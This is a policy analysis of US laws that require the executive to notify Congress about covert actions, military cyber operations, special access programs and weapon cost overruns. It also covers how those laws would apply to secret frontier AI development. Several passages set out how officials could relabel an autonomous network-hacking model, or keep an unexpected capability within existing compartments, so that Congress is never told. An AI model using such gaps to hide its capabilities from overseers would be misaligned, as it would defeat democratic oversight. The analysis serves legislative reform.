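Under the proposed 48-hour rule, Reagan would have been in breach on 19 January 1986. A fixed deadline could not have settled whether he had a constitutional right to wait, but it would have stopped him from claiming that Congress had agreed to the delay. The Senate committee gave this as a reason for its bill. The administration resisted the deadline more than any other part of the bill, and Congress got the rest of its reforms only after dropping it. A legislature that accepts vague wording instead of a deadline to get a bill signed should expect the executive's lawyers to interpret that wording later, perhaps during a scandal.

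A signed document gives the deadline a clear starting point. The finding works well because the executive needs it anyway, to spend money and to protect the officials who carry out the operation. An official who declines to sign one to avoid notifying Congress also loses the authority to act. This law requires no equivalent document for AI development, but a statute could require a senior official to sign an authorization before a large training run or before internal deployment of the finished model. A signature works less well for unexpected abilities. Nobody authorizes these in advance, so the deadline for reporting one would have to run from a test result or from the moment staff noticed it.

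Written reasons are useful only if someone outside the executive receives them while the exception is still in use. The 1980 Act required Reagan to explain why he had given no prior notice, but he could wait to do so until he told the committees. The law still sets no separate date for the explanation when notice is delayed. When the president instead limits notice to eight members of Congress, they receive the reasons at the start and can challenge them. The 1988 bill would have gone further by requiring the president to justify continued secrecy to four leaders every week, which in the Iran case would have meant about forty statements before the story reached the press.

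## "Traditional military activities": how a definition can remove the duty to notify

The rules on findings and notice apply only to covert actions, so they do not bind officials who can fit an operation into another legal category. Section 3093(e) of title 50 excludes several categories from the definition of covert action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), they include intelligence gathering, traditional counterintelligence, traditional law enforcement, and traditional diplomatic or military activities, along with routine support for some of these.

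Suppose a CIA team and a team working for an American general who is preparing an air strike both plan to secretly disable the same foreign radar station. The CIA team would need a presidential finding, and the intelligence committees would normally hear about the operation before it began. The general's team might not need a finding or have to notify those committees.

### The 1991 test

No statute defines "traditional military activities", but the House-Senate conference committee explained the phrase in its report on the 1991 law. An American military commander must direct and control the activity, and it must relate to current or anticipated hostilities involving American forces. Hostilities count as "anticipated" if the president and the defense secretary have approved both the activity and operational planning for the hostilities. The United States must also acknowledge its role in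 the overall operation, or intend to, although it can hide its role in the particular activity. Soldiers who secretly cut telephone lines the night before an invasion would meet this last requirement, because the invasion itself would be public.

It is fairly easy to check who commands an activity. The conferees denied the exemption to anything outside a military commander's control, and they warned that hidden CIA support for a military operation might be a covert action even if the operation itself was not. It is harder to determine whether hostilities are anticipated, because the test sets no limit on how far off they may be and armed forces plan for many wars that never happen.

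The conferees said that whether activities long before any fighting counted as covert action would usually depend on whether they were "routine support". The Senate Intelligence Committee had already given examples of support that was not routine and still needed a finding, such as secretly recruiting foreigners to help an American operation or secretly swaying public opinion in the target country. These limits appear only in committee reports. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider adding such non-routine support to the statutory definition of covert action.

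### "Operational preparation of the environment"

In Pentagon doctrine, operational preparation of the environment covers activities in "likely or potential operational areas" that prepare for a mission, such as scouting a target, building infrastructure or moving forces into place. It can also include secret intelligence gathering.

In a June 2009 report (U.S. Congress, 2009), the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon frequently used this label to present clandestine work as traditional military activity. Officials decided case by case, without clear guidelines, and the committee thought they had overused the label so much that the distinction was "all but meaningless". It wrote that the Pentagon tended to apply the label wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist". As a result, these operations often escaped the intelligence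 committees' oversight, even though exposing them would do the same diplomatic damage as exposing ordinary spying.

The complaint was mainly about intelligence gathering, which does not require a finding whatever it is called. Using the label let the Pentagon avoid its standing duty to keep the intelligence committees informed. The committee said recent talks had made it hopeful of fuller reporting, but it threatened legislation if the Pentagon did not improve. The Pentagon must now give quarterly briefings on some clandestine preparation of the environment, under an authority capped at $15 million. These briefings go to the four defense committees (armed services and appropriations in each chamber), so the committee that complained does not receive them.

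### Congress widens the exemption for cyber operations

Officials disagreed for years about whether a secret military cyber operation outside a war zone was a traditional military activity or a covert action. The conferees on the 2018 defense law, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said this uncertainty had limited the Pentagon to proposing operations it could conduct openly, from computers that others could trace to the United States. They saw no reason to allow extensive secret activity on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in cyberspace. They also complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating the question.

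The 2018 law settled the dispute by declaring that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity" for the purposes of the covert action statute. The provision, section 394 of the U.S. Code's title on the armed forces (*Title 10*), also affirms that such operations can take place short of hostilities, or where there are none. They can defend against attacks, support "information related capabilities", or form part of a military plan, which the president or the defense secretary can order without anticipating hostilities. The exemption also covers "associated preparatory actions".

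Little of the 1991 test remains for these operations. The government no longer has to expect hostilities or intend ever to acknowledge the overall operation. A secret peacetime intrusion that disrupts a foreign government's network could match the basic definition of covert action almost word for word, yet the military could carry it out without a finding. The executive can still choose to issue a finding and treat the operation as a covert action, so it also chooses which committees it notifies. Congress deliberately widened the exemption in 2018, nine years after a committee had accused the Pentagon of stretching it.

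### The notices that apply instead

Congress attached other notices to much of this work. The table compares them with the rules for intelligence agencies.

| Category | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight | Normally before it begins |
| Other significant intelligence activity | Intelligence committees | Generally within 14 days of the agency's decision that it is reportable |
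| Sensitive military operation (section 130f) | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterward |
| Sensitive military cyber operation (section 395) | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterward |
| Use of an approved cyber weapon (section 396) | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterward |
| Clandestine military cyber operations generally (section 394) | Defense committees | At a quarterly briefing |

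The 48-hour notices are stricter in one respect than the covert action law, which still sets no fixed deadline when a president delays notice. They must be in writing, and the 48 hours run from the operation, so officials cannot postpone the deadline by putting off a decision. But the notices always come too late for a member to object before the operation, and each depends on its own definition.

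Under section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, a cyber operation is "sensitive" only if it targets a terrorist group or a country with which American forces are not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. It must also be rated medium or high on at least one measure, such as expected collateral effects, the chance of political retaliation, or the chance of unwanted detection. The retaliation rating comes from an assessment in the operation's planning documents. If the planners rate every risk as low and the collateral effects stay low, notice within 48 hours is required only if the defense secretary decides it is warranted. Otherwise, the committees would hear about the operation at the next quarterly briefing, perhaps three months later. The section also exempts covert actions and training exercises to which every affected country has consented.

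Section 130f in the same title of the U.S. Code covers operations to kill or capture specific people, operations in defense of American or partner forces, and rescues from hostile foreign forces. Congress created this notice requirement in 2013 and added the 48-hour limit in 2016. From 2018 to 2021, the definition excluded every operation in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq, where American troops were fighting. The exclusion covered the October 2019 raid in Syria in which Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, died. Congress removed the exclusion in December 2021, after American forces had left Afghanistan.

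### The case for the exemption

Defenders of the exemption can reply that a committee still hears about most of this work. The defense committees control the military's budget and know its operations well. Each chamber also reserves some seats on its intelligence committee for members of its defense committees.

Speed is another reason for the exemption. A cyber unit that detects an intruder may have only hours to respond, and a covert action finding requires the president's personal approval. The exemption may also protect soldiers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action*, some Pentagon officials have argued that the government can acknowledge a clandestine military operation if someone discovers it, unlike a covert action, and that this acknowledgment gives captured personnel some protection under the Geneva Conventions.

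These are good reasons to let the military act without a finding and report afterward, but they do not explain why the intelligence committees should not receive a copy of the report. The House committee wrote in 2009 that the defense committees could not be expected to oversee intelligence work outside their jurisdiction. In 2023 the Congressional Research Service was still asking whether the intelligence committees heard enough about sensitive cyber operations.

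The defense committees do not always get the information they want either. In late 2025 the military was attacking boats that the administration linked to drug smuggling, and members of Congress were disputing a second strike on one of them. Air Force Times' *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release* (2025) reported that the bill called on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to give lawmakers a copy of each order for the strikes, which suggests that the Pentagon had not already supplied them.

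### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American special operations forces captured Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Federal agents accompanied them, and related American attacks reportedly killed about 75 people, according to Lawfare. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes law enforcement rationale for Maduro capture* (2026) reported that President Trump, Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio repeatedly described the raid as an arrest. The heads of the intelligence committees reportedly learned of the raid only after it had begun. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate committee, defended the lack of earlier notice by saying that Congress does not need to be notified every time the executive makes an arrest.

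The label probably mattered less under the notification statutes than Cotton's defense implies. As PolitiFact pointed out, the covert action law did not fit the raid because the government did not intend to hide its role. Section 130f fits it closely, because the armed forces were capturing a specific person, but the notice it requires is not due until 48 hours after the operation, and by then the news was public. A lawyer might still use the label to argue that the raid was not "conducted under" title 10 and so required no notice.

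The label mattered more in the argument over war powers. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress, where possible, before sending forces into hostilities. In a memo summarized by the House Republican Policy Committee, the Justice Department argued that the raid did not amount to war and that the president has inherent power to authorize law enforcement.

Rubio also used the label to defend his earlier answers to Congress. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of lying when he told lawmakers that there were no plans to invade Venezuela. Rubio replied that they had asked about an invasion and that this was a "law enforcement operation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials can therefore use a narrow definition to avoid disclosure when lawmakers ask them directly, as well as when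 a statute would otherwise require notice.

Secrecy may have been the main motive. Trump said that Congress "has a tendency to leak", according to Democracy Docket's *‘Grave Abuse of Power’*, and Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, told The Washington Times (2026) that such an operation required that very few people know about it. But calling the operation an arrest gave the administration a legal explanation that did not depend on distrust of Congress. It also made it less clear who should investigate. A letter from the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) asked the leaders of four Senate committees (Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Judiciary and Intelligence) to hold public hearings.

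### One AI system under four labels

Officials could relabel an AI system in similar ways. If a military laboratory built a model that could break into protected networks without human help, none of the cyber rules would require notice merely because of this ability. The closest rule is in section 396, which requires a quarterly summary of legal reviews of any cyber capability "intended for use as a weapon". The table shows how four labels could affect this and other notices.

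| Label | What officials could argue | Notice they could avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The model is a prototype that nobody intends to use as a weapon | The quarterly summary of legal reviews |
| Testing | An ally has agreed to let the model attack its network in a training exercise | The 48-hour notices for sensitive cyber operations and cyber weapons |
| A software update | The model is a new version of a tool that has already passed legal review | A new entry in the quarterly summary |
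| Intelligence support | The model mainly collects information from foreign networks | A covert action finding and the 48-hour notices to the defense committees |

The update label would be especially useful to officials because developers constantly revise their models. Each version might differ little from the last, even if the tenth could do things the first could not. Officials would be comparing each model with its predecessor, much as the Pentagon can reset the baseline cost it uses to measure a weapon's overrun.

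Calling the model intelligence support would not remove every duty, because an intelligence agency must still keep the intelligence committees informed. The directive that applies this duty lists as reportable any new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. But the agency decides whether a technique meets that description, and the 14-day period begins only when the agency decides that the activity is reportable. Officials could say that the model only does the work human analysts already did, but faster.

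Unlike the radar team, which carries out one operation, the model could fit all four labels over time. It might be a research project in January, attack an ally's network in an April exercise, replace an older tool in June and collect intelligence in August. The defense committees might hear nothing specific about it until the military used it to disrupt a foreign network, and even then, whether they received a 48-hour notice could depend on how the planners had rated the risks.

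## Special access programs: thirty days' notice and the waived programs

The rules on military cyber operations require notice when the armed forces use a system. Other laws require notice earlier, when an agency creates a special access program, so Congress could hear about a secret AI project before anyone trains a model.

Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the Pentagon uses special access protection when the threat to the information is exceptional and ordinary security rules would not be enough, or when a statute requires it. The Federation of American Scientists describes three grades of secrecy. Officials can admit that an acknowledged program exists, but the existence of an unacknowledged program is classified. Timber Wind, a project to build a nuclear-powered rocket, was once unacknowledged, and the Pentagon's inspector general later concluded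 that officials had not adequately justified the extra secrecy. The Pentagon must report acknowledged and unacknowledged programs to Congress in the normal way, but only a few senior members hear about waived programs, the most sensitive grade.

### The Pentagon's duties under section 119

Spending on secret "black" programs grew quickly during the military buildup of the 1980s. Members of Congress complained that they had too little information to vote on large sums, including money for the B-2 stealth bomber. Congress responded in December 1987 with section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Section 119 required the Pentagon's first reports to cover every existing special access program and show how much the Pentagon had requested and received for such programs in each of the previous five years.

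The law lists five occasions for telling the defense committees.

| Occasion | What the committees receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Total request for special access programs, plus each program's description, major milestones, past costs and projected costs | By 1 March |
| Designation of new programs | A justification, a cost estimate and a list of similar programs or technologies | By 1 February |
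| Start of a program | Notice of the program | At least 30 days before |
| Change in a program's classification, or release of its secrets | The change, the reasons and any planned announcement | At least 14 days before, or later in exceptional circumstances, but always before the change |
| Change in the criteria for designating programs | The reasons and the new policy | "Promptly" |

Congress added the 30-day bar in 1990, and it took effect in October 1991. Before then, the Pentagon could start a program and report it in the next annual list. After changing a program's status, it could also wait up to 30 days to tell the committees.

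The waiting period gives members time to question a program or threaten its budget, although they have no formal veto. But the law does not specify what the notice must contain. It requires the justification and cost estimate only in the annual report on new programs, so if officials started a program in March with a one-paragraph notice, they could wait until the following February to provide them.

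Congress may no longer receive even that later report. The text of section 119 has not changed since 2001, according to the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, and it still includes both annual reports. But a 2016 law, printed as a note elsewhere in the Code, ended the duty to send them after 31 December 2021. The same law ended many other Pentagon reporting requirements. Congress exempted a few reports, including one on the stockpile of strategic materials, but not these two.

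The Pentagon may still send the reports. Its 2024 directive requires its central office for special access programs to coordinate annual reviews and reports that meet congressional requirements. But failing to send the reports would no longer violate section 119, though another law may require them. The annual budget report was the only one of the five notices that had to mention milestones. The remaining duty is mainly to give notice when a program is created, with no regular duty to report its progress.

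### What a waiver withholds

The defense secretary may waive any requirement that "certain information be included in a report" if including it would "adversely affect the national security". The secretary must decide case by case and give the withheld information and the reasons for the waiver to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. These leaders are a different group from the Gang of Eight. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight of them, but the law's definition of the defense committees also lists the two appropriations subcommittees on defense, so there could be twelve if the subcommittees' leaders are counted separately.

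A waiver is easy to justify because almost any disclosure of a secret weapon could "adversely affect" national security to some degree. It also never expires, whereas a president who limits notice of a covert action must renew the reasons at least every 180 days.

The waiver's text covers the two annual reports and the reports on changes in classification, but not the 30-day bar on starting a program. Read literally, section 119 therefore requires the Pentagon to notify the full committees of a program's existence before starting it, even if the secretary withholds nearly everything else. In practice, according to the Federation of American Scientists, only the eight senior members may learn of a waived program.

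Pentagon lawyers could argue that telling a committee's leaders counts as notifying the committee. The law on nuclear weapons programs makes that argument harder, because in that law Congress expressly let officials waive the 30-day wait as well. Courts often treat such differences in wording as deliberate, but it is hard to see who could sue. The Pentagon's rules also describe the waiver power more broadly than the statute does. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) allows waivers only for unacknowledged programs, but applies them to the "standard procedures for reporting to Congress", while the statute covers only certain information in certain reports.

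The end of the annual reports may also have ended the committee leaders' right to withheld information. The leaders receive that information only when the secretary waives a requirement to report it, and if the requirement no longer exists, the secretary has nothing to waive. Congress is very unlikely to have intended this result, but a lawyer could defend it from the text.

Four days before the reporting duty ended, Congress added a provision to a neighboring section of the U.S. Code, *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*. The provision bars the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from doing anything that would limit the defense committees' access to classified programs they could already see, or to new ones within their jurisdiction. It expressly covers special access programs. But Congress did not repeal the waiver, so it is unclear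 whether waiving a new program would now break the law.

### The rules for the rest of the government

The same neighboring section covers Pentagon programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", a lighter way of restricting access to classified information. Without that section, officials could have avoided section 119 by choosing these controls instead. The duties are nearly identical, but in an emergency the secretary can start a program before the 30 days are over if waiting would, in the secretary's judgment, cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The secretary must then notify the committees within 10 days of starting. This exception is much better than the waiver because it has a high threshold and a fixed deadline, and the secretary must still notify the full committees.

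The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, is covered by a separate section of the U.S. Code, *Congressional Oversight of Special Access Programs* (section 2426 of title 50). The agency must send both annual reports, including major milestones, to the defense committees. Its administrator can waive the 30-day wait if waiting "would adversely affect the national security", and then has to inform only the committees' leaders.

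Most other departments follow section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. They must notify congressional leaders, the committees that authorize and fund the department, and each chamber's general oversight committee. A department head can also use a waiver to leave information out of a report, but must then give it to the same committees in another form. A different weakness is that departments must discuss milestones only for a "procurement program", and officials could argue that a project to train an AI model is research rather than procurement.

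The U.S. Code's *Congressional Oversight of Sensitive Programs Not Covered by Other Provisions of Law* (section 3348a) covers sensitive programs that other laws do not, including any similar program "established at the direction of the President", so it would apply to a secret program run by the White House staff. The head of the office must notify the four party leaders and wait 30 days, and cannot spend any money on the program before briefing them. There is no waiver. But the party leaders may know little about the subject, and the section does not require the office to tell the committees that do.

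Intelligence agencies call their equivalents controlled access programs and divide them into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. *Congressional Oversight of Controlled Access Programs* (section 3091a of the U.S. Code) requires an agency head to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders before creating a program, compartment or subcompartment. Work can begin as soon as the notice goes out. For programs and compartments created since 23 December 2024, the agency cannot spend money from the national intelligence budget before giving notice.

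Section 3091a also requires the most reporting to Congress after a program starts. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the same committees and leaders on every program at least twice a year, and sooner if one of them asks. Each briefing must describe the program's activity and document how its results met the stated requirements. Agencies must also report each year which compartments are active and which they have closed.

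An agency must also give notice before moving a capability out of its original program, whether to another program's compartment, a special access program, or anywhere else. Otherwise, officials could move a project away from the committees that knew about it. An agency head can skip this advance notice to deal with an urgent counterintelligence problem or to preserve access during a reorganization. The second exception is worrying because a reorganization is a convenient time to move a project.

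### Presidents who treat notice as a courtesy

Congress has repeated the rule for new Pentagon programs in annual spending laws, which forbid spending money to start one without advance notice. Presidents have signed these laws while denying that they are fully bound by them. In a signing statement in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2006), President George W. Bush wrote that he could give notice in most situations "as a matter of comity", a courtesy between branches of government, but might have to act promptly under his constitutional powers, especially in wartime. He cited the Supreme Court's view that the president's authority over national security information comes from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. President Trump used similar language about a 30-day notice rule in May 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017).

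The Court's remark is weaker support than it seems, because it comes from a 1988 case about a Navy employee's security clearance, in which nobody had refused to inform Congress. Bush and Trump also relied on the need for speed, which might justify shortening a 30-day wait but does not explain why a president could not tell the committees on the day a program starts. Still, the committees can tell from these statements that a president might start a program without informing them and regard the silence as lawful.

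Members who suspect an unreported program have few ways to check. In July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee that the government had hidden a decades-long program to recover and study crashed craft of non-human origin. The Pentagon replied that it had found no verifiable information to support such claims. In March 2024 its office for investigating unidentified objects reported that the alleged programs either did not exist or were real national security programs that people had misidentified. It also reported finding no sign that officials had improperly withheld information from Congress. The Pentagon's account is far more plausible than Grusch's, but most members had to take it on trust because they could not inspect the secret programs involved.

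### A secret training program in five places

Suppose officials give notice on 1 March 2027 that they will train a frontier AI model in secret, under special access or controlled access rules. On 1 September, testers find that the model can break into protected networks without human help. The table shows what Congress would be told if nobody used a waiver.

| Where the program sits | Who hears on 1 March | Earliest start | Next regular report after the test |
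|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Defense committees | 31 March | None that section 119 still requires |
| Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory | Defense committees | 31 March | 1 February 2028, including major milestones |
| Argonne, a civilian science laboratory | Congressional leaders, the Energy Department's committees and the general oversight committees | 31 March | 1 February 2028, with milestones only for procurement |
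| National Security Agency | Intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders | 1 March | A briefing within six months of the last one |
| White House | The four party leaders | 31 March, if they have also had a briefing | 1 February 2028, with milestones only for procurement |

The choice of laboratory would determine whether the armed services committees heard about the program. The National Security Agency also has a choice, because it belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. If it used a Pentagon special access program, section 119 would apply, although the Pentagon also reports on its intelligence programs to the intelligence committees.

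None of these laws requires notice because of the September test. Even the Los Alamos report might omit it, because the report must discuss the major milestones "established for the program", which most naturally means the stages officials planned. If officials had planned only to finish training by August and deliver the model by December, they could report both dates accurately without mentioning an ability nobody expected.

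The test could still lead to notice indirectly. If Pentagon officials decided to raise the program's classification because of the result, they would have to tell the defense committees 14 days before the change and explain why. If the National Security Agency wanted to hand the model to a military special access program, it would first have to notify the committees that oversee it. The agency already has to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", but it would judge whether the test was significant enough to report.

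A new compartment might also require notice. The Pentagon arranges its special access programs in tiers, with broad "umbrellas" at the top and compartments and sub-compartments below. Under its 2024 instruction, each program at every tier counts as a separate special access program, so section 119 would seem to require 30 days' notice of each new one. The deputy defense secretary must also approve protecting "new and novel" critical information in this way. A model that had unexpectedly learned to break into networks might qualify as such information. But the instruction directs officials to group similar capabilities, and they could describe the model as a better version of the hacking tools already in the compartment.

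All of these indirect routes depend on an official changing how the government stores or labels the secret. If the model stayed in the same compartment, at the same classification and in the same agency, the Pentagon could keep the September result to itself without breaking section 119. The March notice might have described the project as research on automated network defense, and that description might have been true when officials wrote it.

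Officials could also avoid most of these laws by never creating a special access program. A Pentagon project to train an AI model under ordinary Top Secret protection would not need the 30-day notice. The committees might find it in the classified budget, but only if officials described it clearly enough for someone to notice. Tying the extra duty to inform Congress to extra secrecy is sensible for stealth aircraft but less so for AI, because a dangerous model could come from a project that nobody thought especially sensitive at the start.

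The Pentagon already reviews every special access program each year to decide whether the protection is still necessary, and senior officials must ensure that the work stays within the program's approved scope. Congress could use this procedure to track progress by requiring notice whenever work goes beyond that scope. This would add little paperwork, but it would give officials a reason to write the original scope as broadly as they could.

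## Nunn-McCurdy: notice triggered by a number, and the resetting of baselines

The officials who would decide whether work has outgrown a program's approved scope are often the ones who wrote that scope. A numerical trigger leaves them less room for interpretation. Congress has used one for weapon costs since 1982, in a law named for Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy. The Pentagon must tell Congress when a major weapon's unit cost has grown by a set percentage. The law was meant to help control that growth, according to Schwartz (2011) in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

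### The thresholds and the chain of reports

The law measures unit cost in two ways. Program acquisition unit cost is the total estimated cost of developing and buying a weapon, including any construction it needs, divided by the number of units planned. Procurement unit cost leaves out development and construction, and it applies only once a program has authority to spend procurement money. Officials adjust both figures for inflation and compare them with two baselines. The original baseline is the estimate from before full development began, and the current baseline is the latest approved version. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* defines a breach as growth that reaches any percentage in the table.

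| Breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

The program manager reports unit costs to the acquisition chief of the Army, Navy or Air Force within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A manager who has reason to believe that costs have crossed the significant threshold must report immediately. The acquisition chief then decides whether there is a breach, and the secretary of that service makes the final decision. The U.S. Code's *Unit cost reports* requires the secretary to notify Congress in writing within 45 days of the manager's immediate report, or within 45 days of the end of the quarter if the breach first appears in a quarterly report. If a manager spotted a breach on 2 January, Congress would hear by 16 February if the manager reported it that day, but might not hear until 15 May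 if the manager left it for the quarterly report.

The duty to notify depends on the secretary's determination, but the deadline does not run from it. That determination is mostly a comparison of two numbers. The cost estimate leaves more room for judgment, because a manager who assumes large future savings can keep the estimate below the threshold for a while.

After a significant breach, the Pentagon must also send Congress a detailed report that explains the increase, describes what officials are doing about it, and identifies the officers responsible for managing the program and controlling its costs. If the report does not arrive on time, the U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* bars the Pentagon from committing money to the program's major contracts until Congress has had the report for 30 days of continuous session. This is a strong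 form of fencing because it applies automatically and continues for at least a month after a late report arrives.

A critical breach puts the program itself at risk. In 2009 the U.S. Congress made termination the default: the defense secretary must end the program unless a written certification reaches Congress within 60 days of the detailed report's due date. The secretary must certify that:

- the program is essential to national security;
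- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability;
- the Pentagon's cost assessment director considers the new estimate reasonable;
- the program matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control its costs.

The secretary must also find the root cause of the growth as part of the same 60-day review (RAND, 2011). A program that is allowed to continue loses its most recent milestone approval, the formal permission to enter its current stage. It generally needs a new approval before it can sign or extend contracts, and it is reviewed at least twice a year until one year after the new approval.

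### How a reset hides growth

Until 2006 the law measured cost growth only against a program's current baseline. The Pentagon could approve a higher baseline and measure growth from there, a practice called rebaselining. There was often a good reason to do this, since managers need a realistic budget and the law calls for new baselines before production and before full-rate production. But rebaselining also allowed a program's cost to rise a long way in small steps without a breach.

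Suppose a missile's original estimate is $100 million per unit, and the estimate later rises four times. The table compares a program that never resets its baseline with one that resets it after each of the first three increases.

| New unit cost | Growth over the original | Breach with no reset | Growth since the last reset | Breach with resets, old law | Breach with resets, law since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
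| $112 million | 12% | None | 12% | None | None |
| $125 million | 25% | Critical | 12% | None | None |
| $140 million | 40% | Critical | 12% | None | Significant |
| $155 million | 55% | Critical | 11% | None | Critical |

Under the old law, the program with resets could have gone from $100 million to $155 million per missile without any notice to Congress. The 2006 defense act closed most of this gap by adding the thresholds for growth over the original baseline. Resets still delay notice, because the critical breach comes at $155 million per missile instead of $125 million. If the plan were for 100 missiles, that difference would total $3 billion.

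The original baseline can also change. Officials must normally leave it "without adjustment or revision", in the words of the U.S. Congress, but a Department of Defense copy of the rule includes an exception. A revised baseline may count as the original if the revision reflects cost growth beyond the critical threshold. The exception is sensible, because otherwise a program that had survived a critical breach would remain in breach permanently, and Congress would learn nothing new from its notices. But it means that the programs with the worst cost growth can have their later growth measured from a revised baseline.

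### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III, a silo-based nuclear missile. In September 2020 the Pentagon approved a baseline of about $78 billion for the whole program. In January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress that unit costs had grown by at least 37 percent, a critical breach.

The breach was critical because the 2020 baseline was still the current one. If the Pentagon had reset the baseline halfway, the same growth could have appeared as two steps of about 17 percent. Each step, and the total of 37 percent over the original baseline, would have been only a significant breach, so the defense secretary would not have had to review the program or certify it.

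The review found a much larger problem than the notice had indicated. In July 2024 the Pentagon put the cost of a modified program at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate, and expected a delay of several years. Much of the growth came from the silos, launch centers and other ground facilities, not the missile. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, nevertheless certified that the program was essential and had no cheaper alternative. He also withdrew the program's milestone approval and ordered a restructuring.

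Almost three years after the first notice, Sentinel still has no new approval. In February 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported that the Pentagon expected to decide by the end of the year. The project involves replacing more than 600 facilities in five states, and auditors have found software delays, according to *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026). In September the Air Force stacked an inert missile upright ahead of a first flight test in 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). New cost figures were not ready that month, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. The plan for the silos was also still changing, and in October *Air Force May Buy Land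 for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reported that the service might need new sites for 120 of them. On 5 December, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported that approval was close.

In the meantime, Nunn-McCurdy has done a poor job of alerting Congress to further cost growth in Sentinel. The program is already far past the critical threshold, so it cannot cross it again until there is a new baseline, which the Pentagon may then treat as the original. If the new baseline were $140.9 billion for the same number of missiles, the cost could approach $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate, before the next critical breach.

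### Quantities, splits and exempt programs

Officials can change a unit cost by changing the number of units. Suppose a program spends $10 billion on development and plans to buy 100 aircraft at $100 million each. Its program acquisition unit cost is $200 million. If Congress halves the order, each aircraft's share of the development cost doubles and the unit cost rises to $300 million, which is a critical breach even though the aircraft are no more expensive to build.

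In such cases, the secretary can skip the withdrawal of the milestone approval and the extra reviews if, without the change in quantity, costs would have grown less than 5 percent over the current baseline and less than 10 percent over the original. Congress still receives the notice and the certification. The exception does not apply if officials cut the order because of rising costs, delays or technical problems.

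A larger order can hide cost growth. If the price of each aircraft rose from $100 million to $150 million, the Pentagon could keep the program acquisition unit cost at $200 million by doubling the order to 200. Procurement unit cost would still rise by 50 percent, which is a good reason to have both measures. Early in development, however, only program acquisition unit cost applies, so this safeguard is missing.

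How purchases are grouped also affects whether notice is triggered. If one program buys both satellites and ground terminals, savings on the terminals can offset overruns on the satellites. The U.S. Code's *Major subprograms* allows, but does not require, the defense secretary to designate parts of a program for separate reporting when they differ significantly in form and function. Officials could also divide a program so that each piece is too small for the law to cover. The procurement threshold guards against this by counting "all planned increments or spirals", meaning successive versions of the weapon, but the threshold for research spending has no such wording.

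The law now covers a program if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion on research and development or $4.5 billion on procurement, according to PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2026), a copy of the current statute. The defense secretary can also designate a smaller program. The spending thresholds recently rose from $300 million and $1.8 billion in 1990 dollars, so part of the increase only reflects inflation.

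Programs on some acquisition pathways are exempt from Nunn-McCurdy regardless of cost. These pathways include rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, which Congress created for projects that should take no more than five years, and one for business systems. The 2026 defense act, signed in December 2025, added software and some associated hardware. The software exemption makes sense because developers revise software continually and may never finish a fixed number of units. But it would probably cover a Pentagon project to train an AI model, so the project's budget could double without a Nunn-McCurdy notice.

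The main law also doesn't cover highly sensitive classified programs, although Congress partly closed this gap in December 2024. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to issue guidance requiring reports to the defense committees when cost growth on these programs reaches the usual percentages. The guidance was to cover programs large enough for the main law once they entered the engineering phase. For each major milestone, a report must give the original baseline date, the current baseline date and the latest estimate. This format is useful for tracking any secret program, because the committees can see a delay even if officials have reset the schedule.

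The 2026 act otherwise left the core of Nunn-McCurdy unchanged. PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* (2026) shows that the act removed the duty to consult a military council on requirements after a critical breach but kept the presumption of termination. The act's larger reform was organizational. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* describes new "Portfolio Acquisition Executives", who manage groups of related programs. If these executives move work and money between programs more freely, any one program's baseline could become less informative.

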